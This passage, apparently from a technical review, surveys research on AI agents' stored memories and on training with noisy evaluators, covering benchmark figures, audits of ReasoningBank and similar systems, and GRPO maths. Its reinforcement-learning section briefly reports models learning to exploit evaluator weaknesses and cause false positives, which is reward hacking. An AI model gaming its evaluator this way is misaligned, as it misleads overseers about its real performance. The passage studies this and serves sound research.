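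Contamination alone doesn't determine whether a memory helps. EHRAgent started from a much lower success rate, and a failed program might still show which database tables to use. It also used four examples at a time, so a bad one could appear beside good ones. AgentDriver used only one example, and a bad path contains little worth copying. Xiong and colleagues didn't test these explanations.

### Do agents copy what they retrieve?

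Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembled a retrieved one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output. They call this the experience-following property. For EHRAgent, they measured output similarity with a code-plagiarism detector. The pattern also appeared with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

Similar tasks often have similar right answers, so outputs could match without copying. To address this, the researchers ran another experiment with AgentDriver in which they retrieved the same past tasks but replaced the agent's stored paths with the reference paths. If the agent were ignoring the stored paths, this would have made no difference.

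The error-free copies raised the success rate immediately. Their advantage grew over time for the memory that stored everything and for the one that used the language-model evaluator, as expected if errors lead to more errors. For the memory that stored only real successes, the advantage shrank, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own runs than with the reference paths. The agent may find its own successes easier to imitate.

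The experiment also helps explain why storing everything was so bad. When the errors were replaced, that memory performed about as well as the one the language model had filtered, so the number of records wasn't the problem.

### Deleting records by judged usefulness

One remedy is to delete records that seem to cause failures. Xiong and colleagues did this using the same evaluator that had decided which records to store. Once the system had retrieved a record about five times, it averaged the evaluator's scores for the tasks in which the record was retrieved, and deleted the record if the average was too low.

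| Agent | Language model, no deletion | Language model, deletion | Ground truth, no deletion | Ground truth, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent | 31.4% | 32.0% | 38.9% | 42.7% |
| AgentDriver | 37.0% | 34.0% | 50.9% | 51.8% |
| CIC-IoT agent | 60.7% | 53.1% | 63.3% | 67.7% |

Deletion helped all three agents when the evaluator used the ground truth. With the language-model evaluator, it hurt two of them, and the CIC-IoT agent lost more than 7 points.

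A short calculation shows how this can happen. If a share s of the tasks that use a record really succeed, the evaluator accepts a share

s·t + (1 − s)·f = f + J·s

where J is Youden's index. Suppose the system deletes records whose tasks the evaluator accepts less than half the time. A harsh evaluator with t = 0.5 and f = 0.05 would accept only 46% of the tasks that used a record with a true success rate of 90%, so the system would delete an excellent record. A lenient one with t = 0.9 and f = 0.5 would accept 62% of the tasks that used a record with a true success rate of 30%, so the system would keep a bad one. Systematic errors are worse, because t and f then differ between records. A record that leads to plausible wrong answers can look more useful than one that leads to right answers.

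The CIC-IoT results suggest that something like this happened. Without deletion, the evaluator accepted 983 of the agent's 1,200 answers. With deletion, the final size of the memory implies the evaluator accepted at least 1,015, although the agent gave about 90 fewer correct answers. An engineer who could see only the evaluator's verdicts would have thought deletion was working.

Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records that the system had rarely retrieved, which requires no verdicts. This shrank the memories by 60% to 85% and lowered scores by at most 1.5 points, whichever evaluator had chosen the records.

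### When the error outlives the record

Deleting a bad record may not remove its influence. Many systems store rules that a model has written after reading past runs. A bad rule can lead the agent to act badly, and a model that later reads the resulting run may write the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction". Deleting the first rule leaves both the run and the second rule in place.

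Their alternative is to keep the runs and their outcomes but throw the rules away. Before each task, a model can write new guidance from similar past runs, which the system discards after the task. They compared this with storing the guidance for reuse, testing each agent on new tasks after ten rounds of learning.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
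| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing the guidance hurt performance in all four cases, and it hurt the weaker model most. The benchmarks supplied the outcomes, so a wrong verdict from a judge can't explain these losses. The rules must have been wrong, or the agents must have applied them to tasks they didn't fit.

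The evidence that bad rules lead to more bad rules is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as bad if agents did at least 5 points worse on tasks where they retrieved it. In most of the six settings, rules written from runs that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged, by up to 55 percentage points. But the paper doesn't give the number of rules in each group. A hard type of task could also make both the old rule and the new one look bad, even if the old rule had no effect on the new one.

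Storing wrong skills may hurt an agent's performance less than lacking correct ones. In another test, Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 tasks that involved using apps. It succeeded on 40% with correct stored skills, 23% with none and 20% with wrong ones, a difference of one task between the last two.

Checking skills before storing them helped one system but not another. On WebShop, the success rate of an agent that reused stored skills rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 had to approve each new skill. When Wang and colleagues gave the approved skills to the system that normally discards its guidance, that system's success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

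### How much damage can a single record do?

One wrong record can ruin a task. In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that store facts about a project, such as whether a branch of the code is protected against forced changes. They changed one record in each of 150 test cases and left everything else the same. The main agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Record | Tasks completed correctly and safely | Runs with an unsafe action |
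|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |

Removing the wrong record prevented most of the unsafe actions but hardly helped the agent finish its tasks, because the agent still lacked the right information. StateWise instead looks for the records that influence a planned action, checks them against the project or asks the developer, and writes the correction back to memory. This raised the success rate to 93.3%. In sequences of four tasks that began with a wrong record, the agent completed 92.7% of the last three tasks with StateWise and 1.0% without it.

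These results are close to a worst case. The researchers designed the tasks so that the record mattered, and in the four-task sequences an agent with no record completed nothing. The wrong records were false or outdated facts, rather than failed runs that an evaluator had accepted. A misjudged run might do less damage if the agent can solve the task without it.

### Do agents recover after following a bad memory?

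In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) tested whether agents notice bad advice once they start acting, using memories written to be plausible but wrong for the task. On 77 WebArena tasks, chosen because memory affected the results, five models followed the wrong advice with their first action 63% to 72% of the time.

The researchers compared each run with one by the same model without a memory. After wrong advice led two Qwen3.5 models off the path they had taken without a memory, they returned to it in only 7% to 15% of cases, compared with 27% to 42% after helpful advice. These figures aren't quite recovery rates, because the original path may itself have failed and an agent can succeed by another route.

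Chen and colleagues also built 231 browser tasks, each with a tempting wrong turn, to avoid relying on tasks chosen for their sensitivity to memory. The memory stayed in the agent's prompt throughout the run.

| Model | No memory | Helpful memory | Wrong memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.8% | 36.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% | 42.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.5% | 53.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.9% | 62.3% | 6.9% |

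Stronger agents lost more in percentage points, as Chen and colleagues emphasise, but mainly because they had more successes to lose. Every model lost roughly 80% to 95% of its successes. Chen and colleagues also built the tasks around the trap, and ordinary bad memories probably do less damage. The results do show that a more capable model isn't automatically better at rejecting bad advice.

Telling Qwen3.5-27B to verify its memory before acting reduced the damage from wrong memories by 17 points, but it also reduced the benefit of helpful ones by 11. In a more selective approach, the agent attempted each task without memory and consulted it only after failing. With helpful memories, the same model succeeded on 50.6% of the WebArena tasks this way, compared with 41.6% when the memory was always present. But the experiment used the true outcome to decide when to consult the memory. A real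 system would need an evaluator for that, and each false positive would end the task before the agent saw the helpful advice.

### Which errors come from the evaluator?

A memory can be bad even when every run used to build it was judged correctly. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, built five kinds of memory from runs labelled with their true outcomes. They then examined 355 cases in which an agent with a memory failed a task it had solved in all three attempts without one. A language model compared the runs and sorted the failures by cause.

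| Cause of the failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The stored lesson was wrong | 70 |
| The lesson was valid but didn't apply to the task | 41 |
| The agent misused a valid lesson | 45 |
| The agent followed one lesson when the memory held a better one | 28 |
| No link to the memory | 171 |

None of these failures was caused by a wrong verdict. The lessons were wrong because a label shows whether a run succeeded but not which actions mattered, so the model writing the lesson had to guess. One lesson claimed that a household task was complete once an object was next to a lit lamp, although the run it came from showed otherwise. Nearly half of the failures had no visible link to the memory. Agents are inconsistent even without a memory. When Lee and colleagues reran theirs without one, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved before.

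A successful run can also be useless or harmful if it doesn't fit the current task. In an ALFWorld experiment, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model the full records of similar past successes, and its success rate fell from 72.4% to 20.1% (*When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*). The stored runs used an older format for some commands, and the agent copied it. Correcting the format, which changed only 19 of 877 lines, raised the success rate to 82.1%. Shortening the records without correcting them barely helped. A better evaluator wouldn't have helped, because every stored run had really succeeded.

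However, an accurate evaluator can help a system find memories that don't fit new tasks. Some of the records that Xiong and colleagues deleted came from tasks that looked similar to the new ones but led to quite different outputs. The system could identify these records because it checked the results of later tasks as well as the verdict on the original run.

To isolate the effect of a wrong verdict, an experiment has to change the verdict and keep the run, the retrieval and the new task the same. Xiong and colleagues' error-free copies come fairly close to this, but they replace the agent's output instead of the verdict, and they cover only one agent in detail. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) uses another promising design, in which chance determines the outcome of a run and a model then writes a lesson from that run for use in a later session.

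Asadolahi and colleagues give some idea of how much wrong verdicts harm a complete system. Their agent turned questions into database queries and stored its attempts with scores it had given itself. It answered 52.4% of the questions correctly without a memory and 54.0% with one, so a self-graded memory still helped a little, as it does in ReasoningBank. When the researchers used a separate signal to lower the scores of suspicious memories, accuracy rose to 56.9%. The inflated scores had therefore removed more than half of the memory's potential benefit. The loss may be larger still, because the correction didn't use the true answers and so probably missed some errors.

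In their other experiments, Asadolahi and colleagues found that replacing the self-grader with a stronger judge wasn't enough to fix the scores. The stronger judges were more accurate overall but tended to overrate the same wrong answers. The researchers also prove that a second evaluator can correct the scores only if its errors are sufficiently independent of the first one's. Running the code or looking up a fact may therefore be more useful than having another model grade the answer, even if that model is right more often.

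## Can a memory system tolerate an inaccurate judge?

ReasoningBank labels its runs with a judge that is wrong more than a quarter of the time, yet agents do much better with this memory than without it. Ouyang and colleagues also replaced the judge with artificial labels and found that varying their accuracy over a wide range made little difference. This is the best evidence that a memory can tolerate a poor judge. However, a 2026 audit on a shopping site found that more than half of the runs ReasoningBank labelled as successes had failed, and that a simpler agent with no memory did better. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the judge in the audit was close to useless and nobody has shown that its errors caused the poor performance.

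### Evidence that ReasoningBank tolerates errors

On the 187 shopping tasks in WebArena, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time without a memory and 49.7% with ReasoningBank. The same model judged the runs, and its verdicts matched the benchmark's checks 72.7% of the time. Over all 684 tasks in the experiment, ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 8.3 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 7.2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.6 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even Gemma 3 12B, a small open model that judged its own runs, improved from 17.1% to 24.1% on the shopping tasks.

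Ouyang and colleagues simulated judge accuracies from 50% to 100% by flipping the benchmark's label for each run with a fixed probability. Success rates were similar for accuracies between 70% and 90%, and highest at 100%. In a later post for Google Research, they describe the system as "quite robust against judgment noise".

Suppose a simulated judge is right with probability a, whether the run succeeded or failed. It then accepts a share a of the good runs and 1 − a of the bad ones, so

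J = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

The range from 70% to 90% accuracy therefore covers J from 0.4 to 0.8, so every judge in it is fairly informative. At 50%, J is 0 and the label is no better than a coin toss, but the researchers don't claim that results stay similar at that accuracy. Their real judge probably had a J of about 0.45, because roughly half of the agent's runs succeeded, and at that rate J equals 2a − 1 however the errors divide between false positives and false negatives.

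### What the label changes

ReasoningBank stores lessons from every run, so the judge's verdict determines only how the model frames them, whereas in a memory that keeps only successes it determines whether the system stores the run. A run with the wrong label can still produce a true lesson. For example, an agent that found the full order history but misread a date has learned where the order history is. ReasoningBank also prompts the agent to discuss at each step whether to use each lesson, which gives it a chance to ignore bad ones.

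Another of the researchers' experiments fits this explanation. ReasoningBank scored 46.5% on the shopping tasks with lessons only from runs judged successful, and 49.7% with lessons from failed runs as well. Adding failed runs lowered the score of Agent Workflow Memory, an older system that turns successful runs into reusable step-by-step workflows, from 44.4% to 42.2%. For a system like this, adding failed runs is roughly equivalent to using a judge that accepts everything. The agent still scored 3 points higher than with no memory, whereas storing everything hurt two of Xiong and colleagues' three agents.

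ReasoningBank's approach also has a drawback when the judge rejects a good run. It stores a lesson from the supposed failure, which may lead later agents to avoid something that worked. A success-only memory would just lose an example.

The agent's success rate fell as it retrieved lessons from more past runs, from 49.7% with one run (the default) to 46.0% with two, 45.5% with three and 44.4% with four. Retrieving more lessons therefore doesn't seem to dilute the bad ones. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the extra lessons bring conflicts or noise, and wrong labels could be part of this. If 27% of labels are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of retrieving at least one mislabelled run rises from 27% with one run to 72% with four. Repeating the test with correct labels would show how much the wrong labels contribute to the drop.

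### An audit of three memory systems

In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) tested ReasoningBank, Agent Workflow Memory and Agent Skill Induction with newer models. All three systems rely on a language-model judge. The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with WebArena's checks on the shopping site, a discussion forum and the shop's administration panel.

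With Gemini 3 Flash on the shopping site, 52.9% of the runs that ReasoningBank labelled as successes had failed. With GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was 59.5%. With Gemini, the judge accepted 96 of the 187 runs, and 40.7% of the runs it rejected had succeeded.

| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 45 | 51 |
| Judge rejected | 37 | 54 |

The judge was right on 99 of the 187 runs, an accuracy of about 53%. It accepted 55% of the good runs and 48% of the bad ones, a difference (J) of only about 0.07. If the system had labelled every run a success, 56% of the labels would have been wrong, so the judge barely improved on having no filter.

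GPT-5.4-mini's memory was more contaminated even though its judge was better (67% accuracy and a J of 0.26). Its agent succeeded on only about 26% of the tasks, so the judge had many more failures it could accept by mistake.

Agent Workflow Memory had a similar problem. On the shopping site, 49.5% of its workflows came from failed runs with Gemini and 52.3% with GPT-5.4-mini. On the forum, the figures were only 10.9% and 19.1%. The system checks whether a new workflow duplicates an old one, but this check doesn't remove incorrect workflows. Some workflows were too vague to help even if they came from good runs. One workflow for totalling past orders consisted only of opening the account page, opening the full order history and sending a summary. It left out whether to check further pages and how to calculate the total.

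### How broken functions passed a test

Agent Skill Induction turns accepted runs into short Python functions, which the agent can later call instead of performing each click. To test a new function, the system has the agent attempt the task again, calling the function first. If the judge accepts this second attempt, the system saves the function to its library.

The test is flawed because the agent can finish the task without the function. Many functions refer to page elements by identification numbers, which can change when a page reloads. The function then fails, but the agent completes the task with ordinary clicks and the judge accepts the run. With Gemini, a third of the functions tested on the shopping site failed at the first step, but the judge still accepted 69% of those runs. With GPT-5.4-mini, 72% failed at the first step, and the judge accepted 54% of those runs. At least a quarter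 of the functions saved with Gemini, and nearly three fifths of those saved with GPT-5.4-mini, had therefore failed when tested.

An oracle wouldn't fix this, because the agent did complete the task. The system needs to check that the function itself ran correctly. Some functions were also too specific to reuse even if they ran. One filled in refund requests with the complaint that the product "broke after just three days of use", whatever the customer's reason.

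### Did the memories help?

Hajimiri and colleagues compared each memory system with an agent that had no memory but a similar token budget. The memory systems had up to 10 steps per task. The agent without memory had up to 15, and a simple rule removed duplicate text from the pages it read. The table gives average success rates over 655 WebArena tasks, followed in brackets by the tokens used per task, in thousands.

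| System | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen 3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, 15 steps | 44.8% (73.6) | 32.7% (90.2) | 42.1% (95.5) |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 39.3% (99.3) | 27.0% (88.5) | 38.0% (115.0) |
| Agent Skill Induction | 41.0% (107.3) | 29.0% (99.8) | 40.2% (125.8) |
| ReasoningBank | 39.3% (82.6) | 24.6% (81.0) | 37.0% (101.9) |

The agent without a memory did best with all three models. The token budgets weren't exactly equal, and with GPT-5.4-mini two of the memory systems used slightly fewer tokens than the memoryless agent. On WorkArena-L1, a set of office-software tasks, ReasoningBank tied with the memoryless agent at 55.6%.

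The extra steps don't fully explain the result. With Gemini, an ordinary agent limited to 10 steps succeeded on about 41% of the WebArena tasks, still ahead of ReasoningBank's 39%. On the shopping site the two were practically equal, at 45.8% and 45.5%, whereas Ouyang and colleagues found a gain of almost 11 points there. Hajimiri and colleagues suggest that newer models already plan and navigate well enough to need less outside help.

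Agent Skill Induction was the best of the three memory systems with every model, despite its broken functions. When a function fails with a visible error, the agent can often carry on without it, as it did in the test, but a misleading lesson produces no error to alert the agent.

### Why was the judge less accurate in the audit?

Surprisingly, a newer Gemini model judged the same shopping tasks with 53% accuracy, while the older one had reached 72.7%. Differences in setup could have affected these results. Ouyang and colleagues allowed 30 steps per task, and their software scores runs with a modified version of the benchmark's checks, whereas Hajimiri and colleagues used the standard checks for every system.

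ReasoningBank's success rate on the forum fell from 67.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original study to 39.9% with Gemini 3 Flash in the audit. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so the step limit or the scoring probably accounts for much of the drop. Stricter scoring would also make the judge look worse, because more of the runs it accepted would count as failures.

Lù and colleagues found that the standard checks also reject many good runs. If a third of the 51 apparent false positives on the shopping site were actually good runs, ReasoningBank's contamination there would be 35% instead of 53%. Nobody has relabeled these runs by hand, so the true figure is unknown.

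Hajimiri and colleagues mainly blame the judge's limited view of each run, which leaves out the pages the agent visited along the way. This is plausible, but the judge's view was limited in the original study too, so it can't explain the difference between the two studies.

### Were the wrong labels to blame?

If wrong labels were the main reason for ReasoningBank's poor results, it should have done worst where its judge was worst. The table compares the judge's accuracy and J values, calculated as before, with ReasoningBank's shortfall against the 15-step agent.

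| Model and site | Accepted runs that had failed | Judge's accuracy | J | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, shopping | 52.9% | 53% | 0.07 | 2.3 points |
| Gemini, administration | 42.6% | 59% | 0.17 | 6.8 points |
| Gemini, forum | 30.2% | 73% | 0.40 | 7.6 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini, shopping | 59.5% | 67% | 0.26 | 12.1 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini, administration | 48.1% | 67% | 0.27 | 1.6 points |
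| GPT-5.4-mini, forum | 60.0% | 75% | 0.20 | 12.6 points |

With Gemini, ReasoningBank came closest to the other agent on the shopping site, where its judge was nearly useless, and fell furthest behind on the forum, where its judge was best. This is the reverse of what one would expect. With GPT-5.4-mini, however, the shortfall was largest where contamination was highest. Six results are too few to settle whether wrong labels explain most of the loss, but they give little support to that idea.

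Agent Workflow Memory fits the idea a little better, as one might expect, since it stores only runs judged successful. With Gemini, it tied with the 15-step agent on the forum, where few of its workflows came from failed runs, and trailed it by 7 to 8 points on the other two sites. Hajimiri and colleagues think the forum's lower contamination may help explain this. But with GPT-5.4-mini, it trailed by more on the forum than on the administration panel, although the forum's workflows were much less contaminated.

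The two agents also differed in more than memory. ReasoningBank ran in its own software, with its own prompts and a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random. The agent without a memory ran in the software for Agent Skill Induction. These differences could account for some of ReasoningBank's shortfall, and the audit did not include a run of ReasoningBank's agent with the memory turned off.

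Some of the failures in the audit were not caused by wrong labels. In one, the task was to list the five best-selling products of 2023. ReasoningBank retrieved a lesson about handling ties in rankings, and the agent focused too much on ties and got the fourth and fifth products wrong. The lesson may have been good advice for the task it came from.

The researchers also note that agents mentioned retrieved lessons 8 to 12 times per task, which they take as a sign that the lessons strongly influenced the agents' actions. But ReasoningBank prompts the agent to discuss each lesson at every step, so a mention could just as well be a decision to ignore the lesson.

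### Are real mistakes worse than random ones?

The simulation flipped labels at random, while a real judge tends to make the same mistake on similar tasks. This doesn't necessarily lower the average success rate. In the simple memory model used earlier, an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks after retrieving a good run and 20% after retrieving a bad one. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, random errors led to a long-run success rate of 53%. If the judge instead accepts every failed run on a fifth of task types and none on the others, and the agent retrieves only runs of the same type, the long-run average is about 54%. However, the success rate is only 30% on the affected types and 60% on the rest, a difference that a test reporting only the average would not show.

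A real judge's mistakes may also produce more convincing lessons than random flips do. A random flip can label any failure a success, even a run that ended on an error page. A model asked to explain why that run worked may write little, or something general and harmless. A real judge mostly accepts failures that look like successes. In ReasoningBank, the same model judges the run and writes the lesson, so it is likely to be fooled again when it writes. A lesson recommending the Recent Orders table would be an example.

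Asadolahi and colleagues found that, in the memories they studied, the most overrated wrong answers also tended to have the most influence on later answers. Random flips remove this connection, because the size of the error has nothing to do with how often the agent uses the run. The researchers think their findings are compatible with ReasoningBank's gains, and that a self-graded memory can help as long as answers that look right usually are right.

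So the simulation probably understates the harm that a real judge of the same accuracy would do. It is unclear by how much, since nobody has compared random and natural errors at the same error rates in ReasoningBank. Even so, the real judge made natural errors on 27% of the shopping runs, and the agent still did far better than with no memory.

### How large a loss could the simulation have missed?

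With 187 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3.7 points. Comparing two judges on the same tasks cancels part of this uncertainty, but runs of the same system also differ by chance. In the audit, ReasoningBank with GPT-5.4-mini scored 21.9%, 27.8% and 29.4% in three runs on the same shopping tasks. The standard deviation between runs was 3.9 points, compared with 1.4 for Gemini.

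Task order adds more variation because it determines which lessons are available for each task. *Lessons from Luck* describes a 2026 study by Ye and colleagues in which two memory methods gave quite different results when the researchers repeated runs or shuffled the tasks.

The memory's total benefit on the shopping site was 10.7 points, so losing 3 points to worse labels would remove more than a quarter of it. If the researchers ran each accuracy level only once, a loss of that size could easily be mistaken for chance variation. Similar results at 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy make a collapse in that range unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate decline.

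### How to measure the judge's share of the loss

The audit did not test ReasoningBank with an oracle as the judge, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from wrong verdicts. The most useful experiment would run ReasoningBank with the real judge and with an oracle, keeping the agent, prompts, step limit and task order the same so that only the labels differ. The difference in success rate would show how much the judge's errors hurt performance, including any that build up as the memory grows.

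Randomly flipping correct labels at the real judge's two error rates would show whether the judge's own errors do more harm than random ones. Running the same software with the memory turned off would show whether the memory helps at all. Another useful test would have the model write lessons without any labels. If it did as well as it does with the oracle, ReasoningBank would have little need for a judge.

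Detecting a 3-point difference reliably would take about 4 runs of each version if results varied as much as Gemini's did, and about 27 if they varied as much as GPT-5.4-mini's. People should also grade a sample of the final results, because the oracle's labels and the benchmark's scores come from the same rules. Perfect labels could partly teach the agent to satisfy those rules, for instance by giving bare answers instead of full sentences.

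The best test of whether a memory system can tolerate an inaccurate judge would use current models. In *Routed Continual Learning*, Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) used a version of ReasoningBank in which models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol judged their own runs, but they didn't measure how often those judges were right or try the same memory with correct labels.

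## How do wrong verdicts affect reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning can tolerate many random errors, because a right answer still earns more reward than a wrong one on average. Training can fail badly when the evaluator has a weakness that the model can learn to exploit. In one experiment, a model reached 85.6% accuracy when trained on correct verdicts and 0.6% when the evaluator had such a weakness, even though that evaluator never rejected a right answer. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and short programs, so the effects on agents are less certain.

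### How does group-relative training work?

GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. How strongly it does so depends on each attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The reward is usually 1 for an accepted attempt and 0 for a rejected one. If the evaluator accepts 2 of 8 attempts, the group's mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each accepted attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6.

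The model learns only from differences between verdicts within a group. If the evaluator accepts or rejects all eight attempts at a task, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that task. A judge so lenient that it accepts every attempt therefore doesn't mislead the model. The same judge would do more harm in a memory or a filtered training set, because every failure it accepted would become an example to copy.

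### Why do random errors weaken the signal?

As before, let t be the share of right attempts that the evaluator accepts and f the false-positive rate. If errors are random, a right attempt earns t on average and a wrong one earns f. The difference, t − f, is J. So if y is 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one,

expected reward = f + J·y

The expected group mean is f + J·ȳ, where ȳ is the share of attempts in the group that are right. Subtracting the mean cancels f and leaves

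J·(y − ȳ)

With a perfect evaluator, the expected signal would be y − ȳ, so random errors multiply it by J. The table shows this for a group with two right attempts and six wrong ones.

| | Perfect evaluator | t = 0.8, f = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, right attempt | 1 | 0.8 |
| Expected reward, wrong attempt | 0 | 0.2 |
| Expected group mean | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Right attempt minus mean | +0.75 | +0.45 |
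| Wrong attempt minus mean | −0.25 | −0.15 |

Here J is 0.6, and both of the differences in the last two rows shrink to 0.6 of their original size.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the result a little. In a large group with the same mix of attempts, the standard deviation would be 0.43 with the perfect evaluator and 0.48 with the imperfect one. The gap between the advantages of right and wrong attempts would fall from 2.3 to about 1.3, or 54% of its original size. Rad and colleagues derive the general formula for this gap, J divided by the standard deviation.

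These are averages, so a single group can still mislead the model. In the example, the evaluator has about a 3% chance of rejecting both right attempts while accepting at least one wrong one. Training on such a group would push the model toward wrong answers, but other groups would usually outweigh it.

### Slower learning, no learning or collapse

Rad and colleagues use this gap to predict how a model changes over training. Let w be the share of the model's attempts that are wrong, σ the standard deviation of the rewards, and η the learning rate. In the simplest version of their theory,

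rate of change of w = −η · (J/σ) · [w(1 − w)]²

Every factor apart from J is positive as long as the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. If J is above 0, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear. If J is 0, training has no overall tendency toward right or wrong answers. If J is below 0, wrong answers become more common until they dominate.

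In this theory, random errors slow learning but don't change its final result. With J = 0.5, training would need roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect evaluator. The Gemini judge in the shopping-site audit of ReasoningBank had a J of about 0.07, so if its errors were random, a model could still learn from its verdicts, but about 14 times more slowly. The formula also implies that a model can't learn a task it never solves, because there are no right attempts to reinforce.

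To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on about 10,000 programming problems, with eight attempts per problem. They flipped the results of the unit tests at chosen rates, then measured accuracy on 594 other problems. The table shows averages over five runs.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Final accuracy | Change from untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
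| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 points |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 points |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 points |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 points |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 points |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 points |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. The collapse at J = −0.1 may look worse than the theory implies because the software gave no reward to answers that exceeded the length limit, even if they would have been right. The model may have written more of these answers as it got worse, which would have lowered J further.

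After 1,410 training steps, the evaluator with J = 0.7 had produced about 73% of the gain from perfect verdicts. A team with a fixed budget would therefore end up with a worse model if it used the noisy evaluator. The experiment stopped at that point, so it doesn't show that noisy training eventually catches up.

Many training methods also penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. According to the theory, training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J puts that point closer to the original model, and more training wouldn't make up for the lower J.

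### Do false positives cost more than false negatives?

Of the two evaluators with J = 0.3, one made only false positives and the other made only false negatives. The one with false positives produced the smaller gain, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are especially dangerous. They relate this to a result about late training, but that result predicts faster progress without false negatives, which would favour the evaluator that made only false positives.

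The division by the spread offers a better explanation. On a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, the strict evaluator accepts about 4% of attempts and the lenient one about 74%. The rewards from the strict evaluator have a much smaller spread, so the same J produces a larger gap between the advantages of right and wrong attempts. In groups of eight, the gap is about 25% larger. (It would be more than twice as large in very big groups, but with only eight attempts the strict evaluator often rejects all of them.)

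By the same calculation, the lenient evaluator is better on problems the model solves more than half the time. So at equal J, random false positives may do more harm than false negatives mainly while the model is weak. This applies only to random errors, since false positives are also dangerous because a model may learn to cause them.

### Evidence that training tolerates errors

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested how the pattern of random errors affects training. Their models wrote short programs to solve problems from the MBPP collection, and the reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. The researchers inverted test results for a whole group of attempts at once, for single attempts, or for single tests. The table shows the highest score during training, on a scale from 0 to 1, with each kind of error at a rate of 10%.

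| What each error inverts | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| Every result in the group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for every attempt in the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Every test, for one attempt | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test, for one attempt | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors that affected a whole group did the least harm. With Qwen3 8B, the average of two late scores stayed within 1 point of clean training at every error rate tested up to 20%, and was 2 points lower at 30%. Scores fell substantially at 40% and above. The estimates are imprecise, and at 20% the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

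The pattern of wrong verdicts matters because of how group-relative training calculates advantages. Inverting every reward in a group exactly reverses every advantage. If this happens to 20% of groups, the model gets the right signal 80% of the time and its exact opposite 20% of the time, which leaves 60% of the signal on average. If all eight attempts in a group failed every test, their rewards would still be equal after inversion, so the model would learn nothing false.

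Errors on single attempts can create a false signal in such a group. If the evaluator wrongly accepted each failed attempt with a probability of 10%, it would accept at least one of eight 57% of the time. If it accepted exactly one, that attempt would get an advantage of +2.6 despite having failed. These false signals point in random directions, so they tend to cancel out over many training steps, but they make each step less reliable.

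The most favourable results come from an unrealistic kind of error, because a real judge is unlikely to reverse all its verdicts on a task at random. The experiment also drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, whereas a real judge may repeat the same mistake. Part of the improvement may also have come from learning to finish programs and format them correctly, which the errors did not affect.

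Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language-model judges, which had to predict from the code whether it would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a peak score of 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training and 0.487 before training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the model peaked at 0.704 early in training, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of right answers, but the smaller one had lower precision. The researchers trained only one model with each judge and didn't identify what the smaller judge wrongly rewarded.

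### Can a cheap judge be good enough?

A larger study, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), tested judges on questions without a single right answer. It trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks. A judge checked each answer against a list of weighted criteria, and the result became the reward. Three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) provided the reference verdicts and scored the trained models.

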